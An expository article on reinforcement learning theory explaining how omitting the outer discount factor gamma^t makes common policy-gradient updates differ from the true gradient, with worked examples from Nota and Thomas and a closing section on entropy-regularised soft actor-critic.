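# When a guarantee proved for one objective does not cover the algorithm in use: the case of discounting

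## Objectives, update rules and what a guarantee covers

In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. A reinforcement learning algorithm usually comes with a theorem showing that adjusting the program's parameters in a certain direction increases some well-defined quantity. The code people run often differs from the algorithm in the theorem. It may omit a factor or replace an exact quantity with a learned estimate, typically because the changed version learns faster. The proof does not cover the changed version. It may still be informative about how that version behaves, but this requires a separate argument.

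One well-studied case involves the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that gives rewards less weight the further in the future they are.

### The basic setting

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step $t$, the agent (the program that learns) observes a state $S_t$, chooses an action $A_t$, receives a reward $R_t$ and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the reward and the new state depend only on the current state and action. An episodic task continues until the agent reaches a terminal state, such as the end of a game, and then a new episode begins at step 0. A continuing task, such as keeping a chemical plant at the right temperature, has no end.

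A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$, which in modern systems are the weights of a neural network.

The discount factor $\gamma$ multiplies a reward's weight once for every step of delay. Suppose an episode lasts four steps and pays 2, 0, 0 and 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$ its discounted return is

$$2 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.9^2 \times 0 + 0.9^3 \times 10 = 9.29,$$

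against a plain sum of 12. Another episode pays 5, 0, 0 and 5, which comes to 8.645 discounted and 10 undiscounted, so the first episode is better on both counts. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the order flips: 3.25 for the first and 5.625 for the second. (The crossover is at about 0.84.) The rewards have not changed, so choosing $\gamma$ is partly a choice about which behaviour counts as good.

A value function $V(s)$ gives the expected discounted return from state $s$ under a given policy. The action-value function $Q(s,a)$ gives the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Values satisfy the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the expected immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. Exact values are rarely available, so many algorithms learn an estimate of them, called a critic, alongside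 the policy.

A value function starts discounting at the state it evaluates. At the last step of the first episode above, the return from that step on is 10, while the same reward discounted from the start of the episode is worth 7.29. A formula for improving the discounted return of whole episodes has to convert the first value to the second by multiplying by $\gamma^t$ at step $t$. Many implementations leave out this factor, known as the outer discount factor.

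### Three objectives

For episodic tasks, Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, set out the two objectives that papers most often state. The discounted objective and the undiscounted objective are

$$J_\gamma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t\right], \qquad J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} R_t\right],$$

where the expectation runs over the episodes that the policy with parameters $\theta$ produces. The plain sum needs some protection against growing forever. Nota and Thomas assume that every policy under consideration reaches the terminal state with probability one, which makes the expected length of an episode finite when there are finitely many states.

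In a continuing task there is no such protection, and the plain sum usually diverges. Discounting is one way out. The other is the average reward, which Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, write as

$$\rho = \lim_{N \to \infty} \frac{1}{N}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} R_t\right].$$

Here a reward at step 10,000 counts as much as one at step 0, whereas under the discounted objective it counts for practically nothing. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) expresses $J_\gamma$, up to a constant, as the expected reward in a state drawn from a distribution that puts weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ on step $t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state visited at step 500 has about 1/150 of the weight of the starting state. People often summarise this as a horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 100 in this case. Adamczyk and colleagues warn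 that discounted agents fail to optimise behaviour on longer timescales.

The discounted and average-reward objectives become more similar as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Multiplying the discounted sum by $(1-\gamma)$ gives a weighted average of the rewards, with weights that become more even as $\gamma$ rises. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) bases its method on the fact that a policy that is optimal for the discounted problem is nearly optimal for average reward if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. How close it must be depends on the task. This result compares the best policies under the two objectives and does not establish whether a particular learning algorithm improves either objective.

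### From the theorem to the results table

Four separate objects lie between a theorem and a benchmark score, and papers often run them together.

- The objective is the function of $\theta$ that the theorem is about, for instance $J_\gamma$.
- The expected update is the average direction in which the algorithm moves $\theta$ from a given point, with sampling noise removed.
- The estimator is what the code computes from a finite batch of experience in order to approximate that direction.
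- The metric is the number that the authors report at the end.

An estimator is unbiased for a quantity if its average equals that quantity. Every estimator is unbiased for its own average, so calling one unbiased means little without naming the quantity. If the average is a direction other than the gradient of $J_\gamma$, taking more samples only gives a more precise estimate of that other direction. Noise and a wrong target can look alike in a training curve, but a larger batch reduces only the noise.

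*A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2022) uses three symbols for the discount factor: $\gamma$ for the objective, $\gamma_A$ for the update of the policy (the actor) and $\gamma_C$ for the critic. Theory requires all three to be equal. Practitioners usually set $\gamma_A = 1$ and $\gamma_C$ below 1, and judge the outcome by undiscounted return. Zhang and colleagues also use undiscounted return in their experiments, reporting the average total reward of the ten most recent episodes. So a single experiment can involve a theorem about one objective, a score that measures another and an update that matches neither.

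The mismatch between objective and metric is the easiest of these to see. Adamczyk and colleagues note that most leading algorithms optimise a discounted sum, while their designers measure total or average reward. They call the discounted objective "a crutch", which seems fair, though there is nothing wrong with using one. But even a good theorem about $J_\gamma$ is at best indirect evidence about $J$.

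### What stochastic gradient ascent guarantees

The gradient $\nabla J(\theta)$ is the vector of partial derivatives of $J$, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Stochastic gradient ascent takes repeated small steps along noisy estimates of it:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha_t\,(\nabla J(\theta_t) + w_t),$$

where $J$ can be any fixed objective, $t$ now counts updates, $\alpha_t$ is the step size and $w_t$ is the noise. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *Gradient Convergence in Gradient Methods with Errors*, give a standard version of the guarantee. They state it for minimisation; turned upside down, it has these conditions:

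- The gradient changes smoothly: for some constant $L$, moving $\theta$ by a distance $d$ changes the gradient by at most $Ld$.
- The step sizes add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. Steps of $1/t$ qualify. Constant steps do not.
- Given everything that has happened so far, the noise averages to zero, and its variance grows no faster than the squared length of the gradient, plus a constant.

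The conclusion is that, with probability one, either $J$ rises without limit, or $J$ converges to a finite value and its gradient goes to zero. If no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$, then $J_\gamma$ cannot exceed $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so only the second outcome is possible for the discounted objective.

The proof adds up the changes in $J$ over all steps. Because $J$ is smooth, each step raises it by roughly $\alpha_t \|\nabla J\|^2$, plus a noise term that averages out, minus an error proportional to $\alpha_t^2$. The errors have a finite total because the squared step sizes do, and the gains must too because $J$ is bounded above. But the step sizes sum to infinity, so the total gain would be infinite if the gradient norm stayed above some positive level. The gradient must therefore keep returning towards zero, and a further argument shows that it converges to zero.

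If the estimate has a persistent bias, the noise no longer averages out, and the process tends to settle where gradient plus bias is zero, which is generally not where the gradient itself is zero. The function also has to stay the same between steps, because progress on one step's function may be a loss on the next, and then the gains no longer add up. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, constructs a new function for each batch of data and improves it by gradient steps. Nota and Thomas point out that the existence of a gradient for a fixed batch does not establish what happens once the data vary with the policy.

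Ordinary practice often departs from the other conditions too. Bhandari, Russo and Singal (2018), in *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, note that constant step sizes are common and that the parameters then never truly converge. Practitioners also train most neural networks with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step using running estimates of the gradient's mean and second moment. For methods of this family, including the newer Muon, Jiang and Xiao (2026), in *Second-Moment Stochastic Approximation Methods*, prove convergence to a neighbourhood of the solution whose size depends on the biases and variances of those estimates. This guarantee covers something close to what people run, but it is weaker than the textbook one.

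### Four claims of different kinds

When a paper states that an algorithm "optimises" $J$, it could mean any of the following:

1. The expected update is the gradient of $J$.
2. The expected update is an ascent direction for $J$: it makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the gradient, so a small enough step increases $J$.
3. Repeated updates converge to a good policy.
4. The algorithm scores well on a benchmark.

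The gradient of an objective is an ascent direction wherever it is not zero, but an ascent direction need not be the gradient of any function. For example, let $J(x,y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(x^2+y^2)$, which has its maximum at the origin and gradient $(-x,-y)$. Adding the perpendicular term $(y,-x)$ to the gradient gives the update $F = (-x+y,\,-y-x)$. If $F$ were the gradient of a smooth function, the derivative of its first component with respect to $y$ would equal the derivative of its second component with respect to $x$, because the order of differentiation does not matter. These derivatives are $1$ and $-1$, so $F$ is not the gradient of any smooth function. Yet its inner product with the gradient of $J$ is $x^2+y^2$, which is positive everywhere except at the maximum, and small steps along $F$ spiral in to the maximum.

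The theorem of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis in fact covers this case. It allows any direction $s_t$ in place of the gradient as long as, for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$,

$$c_1\|\nabla J\|^2 \le \nabla J \cdot s_t, \qquad \|s_t\| \le c_2\,(1 + \|\nabla J\|).$$

A proof that an update is not a gradient therefore does not settle whether the update improves the policy. Neither does a proof that it is one, since $-\nabla J$ is the gradient of $-J$ and following it makes the policy worse. An update helps when it is the gradient of the right function, or at least goes uphill on it.

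Convergence to a good policy is a much stronger claim than either of these. The gradient can be zero at a local maximum far below the best one, and it can approach zero without $\theta$ converging. Suppose an agent makes a single decision, choosing the rewarded action with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and earning 1 for it. The gradient is $p(1-p)$, which approaches zero as $p$ approaches either 0 or 1. Gradient ascent improves the policy here, with $\theta$ growing forever, but a small gradient alone would not distinguish an almost perfect policy from an almost useless one.

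A benchmark score, unlike a proof, measures performance on particular tasks, with particular network sizes and training lengths, and usually by the undiscounted return. Methods that omit the outer discount factor have stayed effective in applications, and Nota and Thomas list the reason as an open question. Their effectiveness is a reason to keep using them, but it does not show that their update is a gradient. A proof that the update is not a gradient would also leave their benchmark scores unchanged.

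### A useful rule that is not a gradient

Temporal-difference learning (TD), a standard way of training a critic, shows how far a rule can get without being a gradient. After a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, the simplest version shifts the estimate $V(s)$ towards the target $r + \gamma V(s')$. This resembles gradient descent on a squared error, except that the target contains the very parameters under adjustment and the update treats it as a constant. Consider three states in a ring, A to B to C and back to A, with one stored estimate for each. The expected update for A depends on the estimate for B, but the update for B does not depend on the estimate for A, so the equality of derivatives fails and no fixed function has this update as its gradient. Asadi, Sabach and colleagues (2023), in *TD Convergence*, describe TD as optimisation in which the function to minimise changes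 at every iteration, which is just what the bookkeeping above cannot handle. TD converges all the same when the estimates are linear in fixed features and the data come from the policy under evaluation. Bhandari and colleagues show why: if $\theta^*$ is the limit point, the expected update $\bar g(\theta)$ satisfies

$$(\theta^* - \theta) \cdot \bar g(\theta) \;\ge\; (1-\gamma)\,\|V_{\theta^*} - V_\theta\|^2,$$

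where the right-hand side averages the squared gap in predictions over the states that the policy visits in the long run. The expected step always points partly towards $\theta^*$, so the squared distance to $\theta^*$ takes over the role that $J$ played before. Nobody can compute that distance in advance, but the proof only needs it to exist.

The guarantee has caveats. The error at the limit point can be up to $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ times the smallest error that the features permit, a factor of about 7 at $\gamma = 0.99$. For data from one continuous run, the convergence rates of Bhandari and colleagues apply to a variant that pulls the parameters back into a fixed ball after each step. Later work covered plain TD, which has no such step, and *A Simple Finite-Time Analysis of TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2024) gives a short proof. More seriously, TD can diverge with nonlinear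 estimates, such as neural networks, or with data from a different policy.

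## Where the discount enters the policy gradient and what omitting it does

The policy's update is usually justified on the grounds that it follows the gradient of the expected return, whereas the argument for temporal-difference learning does not require the critic's update to be a gradient. The justification for the policy's update relies on the policy gradient theorem, which for the discounted objective contains the discount factor in two places.

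### The theorem and its two discounts

Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved the theorem both for the average reward and for the discounted return from a fixed starting state. The discounted case takes only a few lines. Write $\pi(a|s)$ for the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$. The value of a state is the average of its action values, $V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a)$. Changing $\theta$ changes the action probabilities. It also changes the action values, because the same policy goes on to act in later states. The immediate reward for a given action does not depend on $\theta$, so this second effect comes only through the value of the next state $S'$, which $Q$ discounts by one factor of $\gamma$:

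$$\nabla V(s) = g(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla V(S') \mid s], \qquad g(s) = \sum_a \nabla\pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a).$$

The same equation holds for $\nabla V(S')$. Substituting it again and again produces $g(S_0) + \gamma g(S_1) + \gamma^2 g(S_2) + \dots$, averaged over episodes. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, each $g$ is itself an average over the actions that the policy takes, and the theorem becomes

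$$\nabla J_\gamma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \nabla\log\pi(A_t|S_t)\, Q(S_t,A_t)\right].$$

The vector $\nabla\log\pi(A_t|S_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that most increases the probability of the action just taken, and the action value sets how far to move along it.

The gradient of $J_\gamma$ applies the discount in two places. $Q$ discounts later rewards back to step $t$, and the outer factor $\gamma^t$ discounts from step $t$ back to the start of the episode. For example, if $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward at step 12 has weight $0.9^2 = 0.81$ in the action value at step 10, and the outer factor is $0.9^{10}$, about 0.35. Their product is $0.9^{12}$, about 0.28, which is the weight of that reward in $J_\gamma$.

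Changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits, yet the formula contains no derivative of the visit frequencies, because the unrolling has absorbed that effect into the action values. Sutton and colleagues say this is convenient because following the policy and averaging over the states visited gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. This is right for the average reward, but the discounted objective also requires weighting the states by $\gamma^t$. The paper includes these weights in its definition of the state weighting but leaves them out of its remark about sampling, so the omission dates back roughly to the theorem itself.

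### The update without the outer factor

Leaving out $\gamma^t$ and keeping everything else gives

$$F_\gamma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \nabla\log\pi(A_t|S_t)\, Q(S_t,A_t)\right].$$

This still discounts the consequences of each action, because the action values contain $\gamma$, but it gives equal weight to every step at which the agent acts. It is therefore not the gradient of the undiscounted objective either.

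Readers can easily omit $\gamma^t$ by following the main text of *Policy Gradient Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The text assumes $\gamma = 1$ to keep the derivation simple, so its update equation needs no outer factor. The boxed pseudocode covers general $\gamma$ and includes $\gamma^t$, but the derivation of this factor is left as an exercise. Anyone who takes the equation from the text and plugs in discounted returns ends up with $F_\gamma$. In *Understanding Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2022) start from a related problem, the unclear connection between the theorem and REINFORCE, the classic algorithm that uses sampled returns in place of $Q$. Following Nota and Thomas, they blame this lack of clarity for errors in implementations.

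The omission is still common in teaching code. A listing in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes backwards through an episode's rewards, computing each return as the current reward plus $\gamma$ times the return that follows, with $\gamma = 0.99$ by default. It then multiplies the log-probability of each action by its return and adds up the products, and $\gamma^t$ appears nowhere. (The listing also standardises the returns and clips the gradient, so even $F_\gamma$ is only an approximate description of it.)

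In larger systems, the factor's absence is harder to notice. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how algorithms such as PPO run the current policy, store the transitions in a buffer and draw small batches from it uniformly. States then count in proportion to how often the agent visits them, whereas the theorem requires a distribution that gives earlier visits more weight. In episodes of 1,000 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the total weight in the discounted gradient, but only 10% under uniform sampling.

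Some practitioners omit the factor on purpose. The documentation of the software library rllab, in *Implementing New Algorithms (Basic)*, first considers an estimator that gives a reward at step $t'$ weight $\gamma^{t'}$, then replaces this weight with $\gamma^{t'-t}$, where $t$ is the step of the action. This is the same as deleting $\gamma^t$. The stated reason is that the real goal is the undiscounted return, that discounting only serves to reduce variance, and that the new estimator has less bias for this goal but more variance. The change is sensible because the undiscounted gradient gives each of these rewards weight 1, and $\gamma^{t'-t}$ is at least as close to 1 as $\gamma^{t'}$. But even when every weight moves closer to its target, the sum can move further from its own, since errors of opposite sign may have been cancelling, and it does so in the worst-policy example below.

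### Thomas's diagnosis

Thomas (2014), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, identified the missing factor in a family of methods, some of which had been presented as unbiased. These methods follow the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change, whereas the ordinary gradient measures it by how far the parameters move.

Natural actor-critics obtain this direction by using least squares to approximate $Q(s,a)$ with a linear function of the vector $\nabla\log\pi(a|s)$. The fitted weights $w$ are the natural gradient. For the discounted objective, the fit has to average the squared error over the discounted state distribution. The published algorithms instead weighted states by how often they occurred, so they solved a slightly different least-squares problem and moved the policy along its solution. Thomas derived corrected versions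 by multiplying the squared error at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$.

In a small task that shows the effect, the state starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 per step until it reaches 1, whatever the agent does. The reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is $-(a-s)^2$, so the best action equals the state, but the policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and its action in every state is $\theta$ plus a little noise. The best $\theta$ is an average of the states, weighted by $\gamma^t$. It is about 0.5 without discounting, 0.45 at $\gamma = 0.995$ and 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.5$. In Thomas's experiments, the corrected algorithms and a simple hill-climbing search used as a control found the new optimum when $\gamma$ changed. The biased versions of the algorithms stayed near 0.5 throughout.

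In this task, actions have no influence on later states, so an action changes only its own immediate reward, and the discount inside $Q$ makes no difference to the update. Omitting the outer factor therefore removes the only discounting that matters, and the biased update is the gradient of the undiscounted return.

Thomas asked how far this extends, and gave a partial answer for tasks that never end. Let $\bar d(s)$ be the long-run share of time that the agent spends in state $s$. The average reward equals $(1-\gamma)\sum_s \bar d(s)V(s)$, where $V$ is the discounted value, and this holds for every $\gamma$ below 1. By the product rule its gradient is

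$$\nabla\rho = (1-\gamma)\sum_s \bar d(s)\,\nabla V(s) \;+\; (1-\gamma)\sum_s V(s)\,\nabla\bar d(s).$$

The biased algorithms follow the natural-gradient version of only the first term. When the second term is zero, this is the natural gradient of the average reward. The second term is zero if, for example, the policy has no influence on the state distribution, which is a severe restriction for sequential decision problems. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the directions may still agree when it fails.

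Thomas did not recommend the corrected algorithms for general use, because the factor $\gamma^t$ shrinks the updates so fast that data from late in an episode has almost no effect. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the hundredth step has a weight of about 0.00003. One alternative is to end each episode with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step and learn without discounting. This gives the right weights on average, since the chance that the episode reaches step $t$ is $\gamma^t$, but it discards the later data. If early and late states have nothing in common, making little use of late data is unavoidable, because the discounted objective gives almost no weight to what happens late. If the same states recur, late data could in principle inform early decisions, and Thomas suggested off-policy methods, which learn from data that the current policy did not generate in the required proportions.

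The average-reward interpretation does not apply to episodic tasks, because their long-run distribution puts all its weight on the state after the episode ends, where nothing happens. This left open which objective, if any, $F_\gamma$ follows in the setting that most benchmarks use.

### The update as a weighted sum of value gradients

Nota and Thomas answered the question in 2020, and in October 2026 they revised the paper, correcting several mathematical statements and keeping the main result and the original counterexamples. Their starting point is a lemma that expresses the update through the gradients of the value function:

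$$F_\gamma(\theta) = \sum_s d(s)\,\nabla V(s), \qquad d(s) = \Pr(S_0 = s) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\Pr(S_t = s),$$

where the sum over $s$ leaves out the terminal state.

The proof looks for weights $w(t)$ such that adding up $w(t)\nabla V(S_t)$ over the steps of an episode reproduces the update. By the policy gradient theorem, $\nabla V(S_t)$ contains the contribution of a later step $i$ with weight $\gamma^{i-t}$. The update contains each step's contribution with weight 1. The weights must therefore satisfy $\sum_{t=0}^{i} w(t)\gamma^{i-t} = 1$ for every $i$. Setting $w(0) = 1$ and $w(t) = 1-\gamma$ from then on works, because

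$$\gamma^i + (1-\gamma)(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{i-1}) = \gamma^i + (1 - \gamma^i) = 1.$$

The same arithmetic applies to rewards as well as to gradients. The value $V(S_t)$ contains the reward at step $i$ with weight $\gamma^{i-t}$, so the weighted values add up to the plain sum of rewards, and $\sum_s d(s)V(s) = J(\theta)$. Differentiating this product gives

$$\nabla J(\theta) = F_\gamma(\theta) + \sum_s V(s)\,\nabla d(s).$$

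So omitting the outer factor amounts to taking the gradient of the undiscounted objective while treating the state weights $d(s)$ as constants. This is the episodic counterpart of the missing term in Thomas's formula. The value gradients already cover the effect of an action on its near future, as far as $\gamma$ allows. What goes missing is the effect on the states that the agent will reach after the discount has made their rewards negligible. (Adding up the values of all visited states with equal weight gives yet another function, the double-sum objective, and $F_\gamma$ is not its gradient either.)

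Even with a term missing, $F_\gamma$ could still be the gradient of some other function. If it were, the derivative of its $j$-th component with respect to $\theta_i$ would be symmetric in $i$ and $j$, because mixed partial derivatives are equal. By the lemma, this derivative is the sum of two parts. The first, $\sum_s d(s)\,\partial^2 V(s)/\partial\theta_i\partial\theta_j$, is symmetric. The second, $\sum_s (\partial d(s)/\partial\theta_i)(\partial V(s)/\partial\theta_j)$, need not be. If it is asymmetric at some point, no function has $F_\gamma$ as its gradient around that point.

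### A two-state task with no objective

Nota and Thomas then give a task in which the two sides differ everywhere. The agent starts in state 1. Action $a_1$ leads to state 2 without reward, and action $a_2$ ends the episode. In state 2, $a_1$ gives a reward of 1 and $a_2$ gives none, and the episode ends either way. The probability of $a_1$ is $\sigma(\theta_1)$ in state 1 and $\sigma(\theta_2)$ in state 2, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$.

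The agent earns the reward only by choosing $a_1$ twice, so $J = \sigma(\theta_1)\sigma(\theta_2)$. The reward arrives at step 1, so $J_\gamma = \gamma\,\sigma(\theta_1)\sigma(\theta_2)$. In state 1 the choice of $a_1$ is worth $\gamma\sigma(\theta_2)$, and since $t = 0$ there is no outer discount to omit. In state 2 the choice of $a_1$ is worth 1, and here the theorem calls for an outer factor of $\gamma$. Without it the update is

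$$F_\gamma = \big(\gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2),\;\; \sigma(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2)\big).$$

The first component comes from the gradient of $J_\gamma$ and the second from the gradient of $J$. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and both parameters at 0, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\sigma' = 0.25$, which gives these numbers:

| Direction | $\theta_1$ component | $\theta_2$ component |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the discounted objective | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
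| Update without the outer factor | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| Gradient of the undiscounted objective | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The two gradients point in the same direction, so a change of step size would correct the difference in their lengths. It would not correct the update in the middle row, which is at an angle of about 18 degrees to both.

For the symmetry test, the derivative of the first component of $F_\gamma$ with respect to $\theta_2$ is $\gamma\sigma'(\theta_1)\sigma'(\theta_2)$, or 0.03125 at this point. The derivative of the second with respect to $\theta_1$ is $\sigma'(\theta_1)\sigma'(\theta_2)$, or 0.0625. They differ by a factor of $\gamma$ at every point, so for every $\gamma$ below 1 no differentiable function has $F_\gamma$ as its gradient, even in a tiny region. Allowing objectives with kinks does not change this, because $F_\gamma$ is smooth, and any function with a smooth gradient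 is smooth enough for the theorem on mixed derivatives to apply.

If the update were the slope of a hill, the total climb from the policy that never chooses $a_1$ to the one that always does would be the same by every route. Instead, it depends on which state's probability of $a_1$ is raised first. Raising it from 0 to 1 in state 1 first gains nothing, because the agent still chooses $a_2$ in state 2, and raising it in state 2 afterwards gains 1. In the opposite order, the change in state 2 gains nothing, because the agent never gets there, and the change in state 1 then gains only $\gamma$.

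This matters little for the agent in this task. Both components of the update are always positive, so exact updates raise both probabilities and improve the policy on either objective. The update equals the gradient of $\sigma(\theta_1)^\gamma\sigma(\theta_2)$ times a positive factor that varies with the parameters, so it always points uphill on that function, though it is not the function's gradient. The example disproves the claim that the update is always a gradient, but it doesn't show whether the update can do harm.

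### Exact updates that lead to the worst policy

Nota and Thomas deliberately set a minimal requirement that a learning rule should not end up at the policy that is worst under both the discounted and the undiscounted objectives.

The paper first sets aside the familiar trade-off of discounting, in which an agent prefers a small immediate reward to a larger delayed one. In its first example, this preference leads to a policy that is best on the discounted objective and worst on the undiscounted one. The outer factor doesn't cause this, because the only decision that matters comes at step 0, where that factor equals 1.

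The second example is worse. The policy has one parameter, so the agent chooses $a_1$ with the same probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$ in every state, and $\gamma = 0$. At the first decision, $a_1$ gives a reward of $+1$ and $a_2$ gives $-1$. The agent always reaches a second decision, where $a_1$ gives $-2$ and then leads to a reward of $+100$, while $a_2$ gives $+2$ and then leads to $-100$. Later actions don't affect the rewards. Always choosing $a_1$ gives $+1$ on the discounted objective, which at $\gamma = 0$ counts only the first reward, and $1 - 2 + 100 = 99$ in total. Always choosing $a_2$ gives $-1$ and $-99$, so it is worse on both measures.

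With $\gamma = 0$ the action values contain only immediate rewards. The states then push on $\theta$ as follows:

| State | Expected immediate reward | Contribution to the update | Outer factor in the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | $2p - 1$ | $2p(1-p)$ | 1 |
| Second decision | $2 - 4p$ | $-4p(1-p)$ | 0 |
| Later states | $\pm 100$, whatever the action | 0 | 0 |

The discounted gradient applies the last column and equals $+2p(1-p)$, so $p$ rises towards 1. The update without the outer factor adds the unweighted contributions and equals $-2p(1-p)$. This is negative for every finite $\theta$, so $\theta$ falls at every step. It cannot converge to a finite value, because the update would stay nonzero there and the step sizes sum to infinity. So $p$ goes to 0 and the returns approach $-1$ and $-99$, the lowest that any policy could achieve on each objective, even one free to act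 differently in each state. The updates are exact, so sampling noise and critic errors do not contribute to this result.

The undiscounted gradient is $198p(1-p)$. Its coefficient exceeds the update's $-2$ by 200 because the update omits the term $\sum_s V(s)\nabla d(s)$, which is the effect of the second decision on which of the two large payoffs the agent reaches. The discounted gradient's coefficient, $+2$, is also a very poor estimate of 198, but it has the right sign and is slightly closer. So the bias argument in the rllab documentation is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it does not always hold.

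A discount of 0 is extreme, but Nota and Thomas note that longer tasks produce the same effect at 0.99 and above. In one version, 100 steps separate the two decisions and 1,000 separate the second decision from its large payoff, with nothing at stake in between. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted gradient is about $+0.54\,p(1-p)$, the undiscounted gradient is still $+198\,p(1-p)$, and the update without the outer factor is about $-1.99\,p(1-p)$. That update again drives the agent to choose $a_2$ every time, which is the worst a policy with one shared parameter can do on either objective.

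The example depends on the shared parameter. With separate parameters for the two decisions, the agent would learn $a_1$ at the first and $a_2$ at the second. This policy has a very poor total return ($+1 + 2 - 100 = -97$) but is optimal on the discounted objective, as expected at $\gamma = 0$. Wang and colleagues prove, under conditions on the task, that tabular policies reach the best discounted return without the outer factor. Nota and Thomas argue that sharing is not contrived, because it occurs whenever an agent cannot observe the full state or uses a function approximator such as a neural network. The textbook chapter *Policy Gradient Methods* gives a standard example, a short corridor of three states that look identical to the agent, one of which reverses the effect of moving left and right. The large, exactly opposed incentives in the worst-policy example are much less typical than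 the sharing itself, and a constructed example cannot show how often they arise in real tasks.

*An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) keeps $\gamma^t$ in its theory because the mathematics requires it, and adds that omitting it "is not harmful". That may be a fair remark about common experience, but it is false as a general statement about the update.

The two examples also fail in opposite ways. In the two-state task, the update is not the gradient of any function, yet it leads to the best policy. In the worst-policy task, the update is a gradient, because there is only one parameter and any continuous function of one variable is the derivative of some function. Here the update $-2p(1-p)$ is the gradient of $-2p$, which rewards the wrong behaviour.

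### What the result covers

The October 2026 revision limits the theorem to the expected update in episodic tasks, summed over whole episodes of the current policy, with exact action values and no entropy terms (bonuses for keeping the policy random). Within that setting, the theorem establishes a failure in general but not in every task. When episodes last a single step, there is no outer discount to omit, and at $\gamma = 1$ the update is the true undiscounted gradient. Thomas's task with the steadily rising state is also an exception, because the update is the undiscounted gradient at every $\gamma$.

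Replay-based methods store old transitions and learn from them repeatedly. The states in their updates come from a mixture of past policies, so the expected update is a different function of $\theta$, and the proof does not apply to it without further work. The missing discount factor is only one of several ways these updates differ from the one in the theorem.

Natural-gradient methods multiply the update by a matrix that depends on $\theta$. This changes the derivatives in the symmetry test, so the revision draws no conclusion about these methods from the two-state example. With a single parameter, however, the matrix is a positive number that changes the speed of the update but not its direction. The natural-gradient version of the exact update in the worst-policy task would therefore still move toward $-99$.

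PPO and its predecessor, trust region policy optimisation, each build a surrogate objective from a batch of data. Nota and Thomas do not dispute that this surrogate has a gradient while the batch is fixed. As explained earlier, the existence of that gradient does not settle what happens when the data change with the policy. The two-state example also does not show that PPO fails to improve the policy.

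## The double-sum objective in entropy-regularised learning

Nota and Thomas's theorem does not cover methods that learn from replayed transitions, so these methods need a separate justification. For soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method of this kind, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) proved in *Soft Actor-Critic* that an idealised version converges to the best available policy. Their theorem is about discounted values, but the objective at the start of the paper has no discount, and an appendix presents a double sum as the objective optimised under discounting. On some tasks, the double sum ranks policies in the opposite order to the values in the theorem.

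### Rewarding randomness

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that observes the full state loses nothing by always choosing the same action in the same state. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for keeping the policy random. The bonus is proportional to the entropy of the action probabilities,

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s),$$

which is zero if the policy always picks the same action and highest if it picks all actions equally often. The first equation in the SAC paper is

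$$J_{\text{ent}}(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[R_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|S_t))\right],$$

where $T$ is the last step and the temperature $\alpha$ sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. Suppose an agent makes a single decision, in which $a_1$ pays 1 and $a_2$ pays nothing. The best probability of $a_1$ is then $\sigma(1/\alpha)$, which is 73% at $\alpha = 1$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 0.1$. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the ordinary objective returns.

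Haarnoja and colleagues argue that the bonus improves exploration and keeps the policy choosing among several almost equally good actions. The bonus also makes the best policy depend on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect on that policy as dividing $\alpha$ by 10. They tuned this scale separately for each task and used values between 5 and 20.

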